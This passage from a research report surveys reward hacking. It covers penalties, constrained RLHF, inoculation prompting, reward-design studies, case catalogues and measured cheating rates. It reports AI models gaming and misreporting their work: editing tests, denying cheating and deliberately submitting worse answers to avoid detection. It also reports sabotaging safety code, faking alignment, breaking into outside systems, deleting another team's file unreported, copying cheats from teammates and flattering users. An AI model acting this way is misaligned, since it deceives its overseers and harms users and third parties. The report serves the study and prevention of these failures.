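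The method also reacts only after a pattern has appeared. The share of replies with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until one of the penalties covered it.

An alternative to penalties is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs on its original 30,000 comparisons and about 15,000 new ones, in which the better answer avoided the listed patterns. The counsellor trained on the new reward model still got worse while its score rose, and it fell into mostly different patterns. This result supports changing the penalties throughout training, although it comes from a single attempt at repair.

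### Constraints with a separate cost model

Two papers from 2023 applied constraints to language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements trained a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero. The language model then learned to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rose whenever the average exceeded that limit.

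After three rounds of this training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from about 53 percent to about 2.5 percent, and evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Using fixed weights for helpfulness and harmlessness balanced the two goals less well. Judging them separately helped because people no longer had to decide how much harm an answer's helpfulness could excuse. However, the limit applied to the average harm score, so very safe answers could offset a few harmful ones.

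Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints against reward hacking. When a reward adds up several measures of quality, each is a useful guide only up to a certain score, and pushing it higher makes the text worse. The researchers found these turning points for a small dialogue model and used adjustable multipliers to hold each measure near its turning point. This prevented the decline in quality that fixed weights caused. But finding the turning points requires some measure of true quality, and each point shifts when the other measures in the sum change.

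In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) place the limit on the hacking instead. Their method compares a model's answers from before and after training to reconstruct the reward it seems to have learned, then splits this reward into many features. The features that are unusually strong in a few hundred known examples of reward hacking make up the hacking part of the reward, and the rest make up the clean part.

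Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model in several ways. One method multiplies the hacking part by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the clean part. Another maximises the clean part and adjusts a multiplier to keep the average hacking part within a limit, usually 10 to 20 percent of its original level.

| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
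| Original training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Fixed weight on hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit on hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The first two columns of figures come from an experiment with a known true reward, and the last column comes from an experiment on overcautious models. In both experiments, the fixed weight and the adjusted multiplier did almost equally well, and much better than a general limit on drift. Knowing what to penalise evidently mattered more here than how the weight was set.

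Beigi and colleagues also say the limit guarantees that there will be little hacking once training settles. The guarantee can cover only the features they identified, and they acknowledge that identifying these requires some idea of what the hacking looks like.

### Changing what the cheating teaches

A model that cheats on tests may learn more serious misbehavior from doing so. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In unrelated situations, and without being trained to, these models also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code written for safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

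One remedy the researchers tested is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then drop that instruction when they use the model. The models in the study still cheated on the coding tasks, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule, so rewarding it for cheating doesn't also reinforce rule-breaking.

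The same technique can reduce cheating itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an October 2025 experiment that trained a model on examples of cheating, using prompts that asked it to cheat. The model did not learn to cheat when the prompt did not ask it to.

*Countdown-Code* reports a less favourable result. Its models cheated almost every time during training, when an instruction pointed out the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. But the true reward of Qwen2.5-7B dropped early in training and only partly recovered, so it ended up worse at the task than with penalties or filtered examples, presumably because it got little practice at solving problems while it was cheating. This result is compatible with the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues, who mainly asked whether the cheating would spread to other behaviour.

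A model trained this way can still cheat, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction might bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour, which then appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts could miss it.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to make cheating removable in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, which Anthropic published on its blog in October. Their method, GRAFT, designates a set of the model's parameters to hold what it learns from cheating. When a detector flags an answer, training changes only those parameters, which the developer later deletes. The reward doesn't depend on whether the detector flags an answer, so the model has no direct incentive to avoid being flagged.

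Hu and colleagues found that deleting these parameters can also prevent cheats that the detector missed, while the model still learns the intended task. If this holds more widely, a detector would only need to catch enough cheats to direct the learning of cheating into these parameters, whereas a penalty has to ensure that cheating doesn't increase the model's reward on average. So far, they have tested GRAFT only on small models with simple detectors.

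Developers can also close the loophole instead of changing how the model learns from it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

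## Studies of how people write reward functions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the faults in the training tasks or picked them in advance. To find out which mistakes designers make on their own when writing rewards, other researchers have examined published reward functions, watched people write new ones and, more recently, tested rewards that language models wrote.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

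In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten closely and usually wrote to the authors for details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

They propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault:

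- It includes helper rewards that may change the best policy.
- It disagrees with people about which of two trips is better.
- It accepts more or less risk than people would.
- It has a loophole that a trained policy has learned to use.

The other four are warning signs. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters or count the same outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover the same dent. The designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error, or not described it fully.

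Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, for example by penalising lane changes or distance from the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of those eight separated its shaping rewards from the main reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

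For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return, although one of those seven was for a racing video game. The table shows four of the nine.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
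|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Three of these rewards subtract 10 points for a collision, but the penalty has very different effects. At the roundabout, the car earns about 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at the ideal speed, so a collision cancels out a fifth of a second of driving. Staying parked would score higher than crashing only if the penalty exceeded 661.5 points. At the intersection, the car earns only 1 point for getting across, so a 10-point penalty is enough to make crashing score lower than staying parked.

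### The indifference-point test

Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a very low standard, so the third check asks how much risk of a crash a reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that end safely, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

p × G_safe + (1 − p) × G_crash = G_parked,

where each G is a return. Solving for p gives

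p = (G_parked − G_crash)/(G_safe − G_crash).

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points per step, and a step lasts a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so it returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after ten steps returns −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit loses 1 point. So

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

This is about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway, so the car drives the length of about 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 kilometres, per crash. If it crashes less often than that, driving scores higher than staying parked under this reward. Including the original paper's discount factor of 0.99 raises the figure only to about 0.14 kilometres.

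Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the most collisions per kilometre of any age group. The researchers multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions and an intersection is more dangerous per metre than an average road, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. By Knox and colleagues' figures, the drunk teenager drives around 2,000 kilometres per collision. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require the same level of safety.

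Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should reflect how much risk is acceptable in the real task, regardless of how well the agent currently drives. They are replying to the objection that an agent with such a large penalty would learn never to move, much as large lava penalties slowed learning in the grid world. A designer who needs to be lenient early in training can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

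They also suggest sizing penalties in proportion to harm by measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price. A reward for distance covered gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second.

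### Watching people design a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also written a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result.

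Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward function. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

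One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. Each number seems reasonable, but an agent earns the most from this reward function by staying at the water and drinking forever.

Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the maximum on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time and averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points per step. An agent that goes for food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking to the water and earns 2.7 walking back. Its total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The real average is lower, because the agent will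 often get thirsty again on the way back.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of participants wrote a reward function whose best policy was right for the task, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants used reward shaping.

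Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud. 83 percent ranked the states by how good each seemed, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the faulty rewards. The bicycle in the earlier section rode in circles because of the same oversight.

The study also found that people had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant's earlier reward scored about 138,000 with one algorithm, while the reward they submitted scored about 1,000. But this test didn't account for the algorithm each participant had chosen, so it doesn't distinguish rewards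 that fit one algorithm too closely from rewards that were bad choices.

Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean identical rankings). A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error may therefore have to start again after changing another setting.

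Knox and colleagues examined research papers, and Booth and colleagues watched people solve a toy problem, so neither study shows how often rewards in commercial products have similar faults. Booth and colleagues also had no comparison group that designed rewards by another method. The results show that people who use trial and error often make these mistakes, but not that another method would prevent them.

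### Checking a reward against preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the earlier check of ranking complete episodes by preference into a score. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of episodes, and a program checks whether the better episode in each pair also has the higher return. Leaving aside ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree)/total pairs.

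It ranges from −1 to 1. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a trajectory being the record of an episode.

In their driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six possible comparisons, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

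The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. With 20 episodes there are 190 pairs, so a reward that ranks only one pair wrongly scores 0.99, even if that mistake is dangerous. A designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger and thirst task. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 93 percent of the time with the coefficient, compared with 65 percent without it. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. But the preferences came from the task's true score, so they were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

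*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 percent if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Designers who saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

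### Treating a written reward as evidence

A system can also allow for the designer's mistakes by not taking the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the environment they had in mind. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that designers tend to choose rewards that produce truly good behaviour in the training environment. From this, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward:

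P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a building with carpet and tiles, and subtracts 1 point per step on either. If the designer wanted the robot to avoid carpet, this reward would have produced bad behaviour in training, so the designer probably didn't want that. But the building had no wet floors, so the reward would have worked there whether the designer considers wet floors harmless or dangerous, and it is no evidence of either view.

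The robot then moves to a building where a six-step route crosses a wet floor and a ten-step route goes round it. The written reward, taken literally, favours the short route. If stepping on the wet floor might really carry a 100-point penalty, the short route could score anything from −6 to −106, while the long one scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan cautiously when it is uncertain, so it would take the long route. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking. However, a cautious agent also avoids new things that are harmless.

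Booth and colleagues' results partly support the assumption, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But 17 percent wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layout, and a system that treats those rewards as evidence of good behaviour in training could reach the wrong conclusion.

Another option is to show designers where their reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for environments that expose faults. In one case, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars, although a simple measure of difficulty might have rated that road as easy. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show how well people would use the results.

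### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In a typical method, a model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best function after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most searches for a reward function trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

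Some of the policies scored well while behaving badly. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Humanoid robots learned to flail forward instead of walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than three-quarters of the available score, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural.

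The problem was partly due to loopholes in the reference rewards that people had written for these benchmarks. Those rewards produced the scores, and the language model never saw their code. Two simple policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well.

Later rounds of revision didn't bring the model's rewards closer to the reference rewards overall, and a reward's closeness to the reference didn't predict how well its policy would score. The researchers think later rounds mostly adjusted the weights in a sum, which is what the driving researchers did by hand. This kind of search selects rewards that train well under particular settings, so it could produce the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

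The instructions can also encourage people's habit of scoring each state separately. *RDA* (2026) includes a prompt that tells GPT-5 to scale each part of the reward to between 0 and 1, add the parts with weights, and give a large one-time reward for success. This limits the reward for each step but not for a whole episode. If a robot can earn nearly 1 point per step by holding its hand next to a button, it earns almost 500 points in 500 steps. If pressing the button earned 100 points and ended the episode, the robot would earn more by keeping its hand there than by pressing the button right away.

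Other mistakes come from writing code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists cases where a language model misinterpreted the environment's programming interface when writing a reward, especially when given a basic prompt. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study couldn't make that mistake, because they only had to choose four numbers. None of these studies gives people and language models the same task, so they can't show which makes more mistakes.

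Checking the results is difficult for both people and models. In the comparison of six methods, two of the researchers watched videos of the policies and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly for the humanoids (0.26). Two raters can't represent people in general, but part of the problem is that force and exact speed are hard to judge from a video. The researchers therefore recommend giving an AI judge the relevant measurements, such as the robot's speed for a speed task.

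## Records of specification gaming, from simulations to deployed models

Krakovna and colleagues began a catalogue of specification gaming that held about 60 cases by April 2020. They merged older lists and added cases that other researchers sent in. A case therefore enters the catalogue only if someone notices the behaviour, considers it a fault and reports it.

Whether an unexpected way to score well is a fault can be a matter of judgement. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts and proved pivotal, and this was the kind of solution its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. A researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm learns may even count it as a success when the algorithm finds a loophole.

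### Seven cases and their repairs

The table sorts seven cases by the fault in the design. Krakovna and colleagues describe the first three.

| Fault | Intended goal | What scored well | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong thing | Stack a red block on a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | The agent flipped the red block over | Also require the block to be upright and aligned with the blue one (suggested) |
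| Sensor that the agent can fool | Grasp an object | Approval from people watching through a camera | A simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object | Lines in the scene to help people judge depth |
| Simulator bug | Walk | Presumably distance | A simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid | None recorded |
| Missing penalty | Follow a marked path | Staying on the path | A Lego robot went back and forth along the first straight stretch | A reward for moving forward |
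| Score that the system can edit | Discover useful rules of thumb | Credit for helping with discoveries | One rule took credit for what other rules had done | Scoring code that the rules can't change |
| Overlooked shortcut | Walk or crawl to a target | Reaching the target | Simulated creatures evolved to be tall and fell over onto it | A more distant start for taller creatures |
| Test that the system can recognise | Evolve without reproducing faster | Passing a test of reproduction rate | Simulated organisms stopped reproducing during the test | A test without the cues that gave it away (partly failed) |

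The reward for stacking depends on the height of the red block's bottom face. If the blocks are the same size, that face is one block's height above the table whether the red block sits on top of the blue one or lies upside down on the table. Both positions earn the same reward, and flipping a block is much easier than stacking it.

The reward for the Lego robot, from a 2004 paper, had the same fault as the circling bicycle's, since the robot lost nothing by going backwards. The robot's sensors were too limited for its designers to reward progress along the path, so they rewarded the forward action instead. They probably saw no need for a penalty because the only actions were forward, left and right. However, the robot could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of these actions.

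Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, the program that edited its own score, in the early 1980s to find new rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. Eurisko and the two evolution experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they are examples of specification gaming but not of reward hacking. They show that the same faults arise when any automatic process selects for a score.

### Repairs that moved the problem

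In a 2011 experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to stop mutations from raising the reproduction rate. They paused the simulation after each mutation, tested the organism separately and rejected it if it reproduced faster. Some organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When the researchers removed the cues that identified the test, other organisms evolved to play dead at random, and some of those passed by luck.

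In the Atari game Road Runner, agents similarly learned to get killed near the end of the first level so they could repeat it and collect more points. In 2017, researchers trained a second network on human examples to block the fatal moves. The agent learned to get killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the network made mistakes.

Both repairs relied on a detector, and in both cases the system found behaviour that the detector missed. Eurisko's programmers instead removed the program's ability to change the scoring code. That may be more reliable, but a few anecdotes can't establish this, because nobody tried different repairs on the same fault. Case records show that a fault can occur, but researchers need controlled comparisons like those in *Countdown-Code* and Wong and colleagues' experiments to find out which repair works best.

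### Flattery, goblins and cheating in released models

Similar faults have reached products with millions of users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

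A weighted sum of rewards can start to favor flattery even when no single term looks wrong. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the weight on user ratings exceeds 0.4 times the weight on the main reward. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with some users had both looked good. A few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to approve releases didn't include one for sycophancy.

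In 2026, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins, to the rewards used in training. Training for an optional "nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. Similarly, Baldo and colleagues' story-writing model learned to put "galactic" in almost every story.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that cheated on tasks by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked them, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain these cases.

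A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. So a developer can't rely on a model's own account to find out whether it cheated. In some cybersecurity tests, models looking for the answers have broken into real outside systems.

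### From cases to rates

A larger collection of cases doesn't by itself show how often reward hacking happens. The website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. It describes them as reports rather than verified events. A language model sorted them into categories and labelled 217 of them (6 percent) as reward hacking.

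That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often models cheat per task. A model that cheats once in 1,000 tasks will cheat 10,000 times in ten million tasks, and a model that cheats once in ten tasks will reach the same number in only 100,000. People are also more likely to report a deleted folder than a test that the agent quietly edited, because they may never notice the edit.

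To estimate how often models cheat, researchers have to count every attempt and recognise every cheat. *ImpossibleBench* does this by giving a model programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Code that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass counts as a cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made it easy for agents to edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers, then compared three ways of detecting this. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted loopholes in realistic computer tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

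The measured rate of cheating can change by a factor of ten or more depending on how carefully runs are audited. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

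Many of these cheats were internet searches for published solutions, and the ordinary prompt didn't forbid those. The rate therefore partly measures how models interpret an incomplete instruction. A strict prompt with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure reduced what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

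### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table gives rates from the tracker and from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
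| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios, and each model's rate is the average across them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. With so few scenarios, the uncertainty intervals are wide, running from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 63 percent is too large for chance to explain.

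Gray Swan uses "reward hacking" more broadly than this report does. It tests finished models, and it counts actions that cross a boundary as well as those that fool a scorer. One example is what the earlier sections call a side effect: an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Newer models from the same developer tend to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini comparison is less exact because Google uses the name Flash for smaller, faster models. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

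### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that rarely cheats alone may behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on the ImpossibleBench idea. Each programming problem came with one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

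When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record did.

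Examples had a stronger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", then cheated.

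Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied it more often than the same cheat with a different label. Any cheat, even a rejected one, also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied rejected ones. The second explanation matters for designing penalties because rejecting a cheat removes its reward but leaves the method visible. Keeping rejected code out of the shared record might therefore help.

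Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating when they move to a new problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Nobody had labelled any work in those networks as accepted, which may explain the difference.

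Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The models' weights stayed fixed, so a developer who tested each agent alone could miss this behaviour.

### Models that follow the grader

A low cheating rate has two possible explanations. The model may be trying to do what its user wants, or it may be trying to do what it expects a grader to reward, and expect graders to penalise cheating. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the user and the grader want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it:

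1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, saying for example that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones.
2. They train one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

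If the model follows the grader, the first copy uses them more often. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it expects the evaluator to prefer.

Højmark and colleagues express the difference between the copies in log-odds, where a rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). They applied the test to four snapshots of an OpenAI o3 model from a training run to improve its capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other three authorities changed much less. The increase in the grader's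 gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
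| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In a test that rewarded honesty, the late snapshot would have looked more honest than the early one. Yet it broke its promise more than twice as often when it believed the grader rewarded only task completion. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports.

The method also passed a check on models that another group had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

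The o3 snapshots were not released models, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But gpt-oss-120b was released, and it favoured the grader by 33 points before anyone trained it to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also cite developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. Because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", the model then submitted a deliberately worse solution, which a test for impossibly high scores would miss.

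The falling rates are still good news for users, because much of the work people give agents resembles the tests, but they don't show that reward-seeking has fallen too. If a model avoids cheating because it expects a check, a better detector can lower the measured rate without changing what the model does when it expects none. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model may still recognise that it is taking a test. Running Højmark and colleagues' method on the models with the lowest cheating rates would help to show whether those models seek reward less or avoid cheating because they expect a check.
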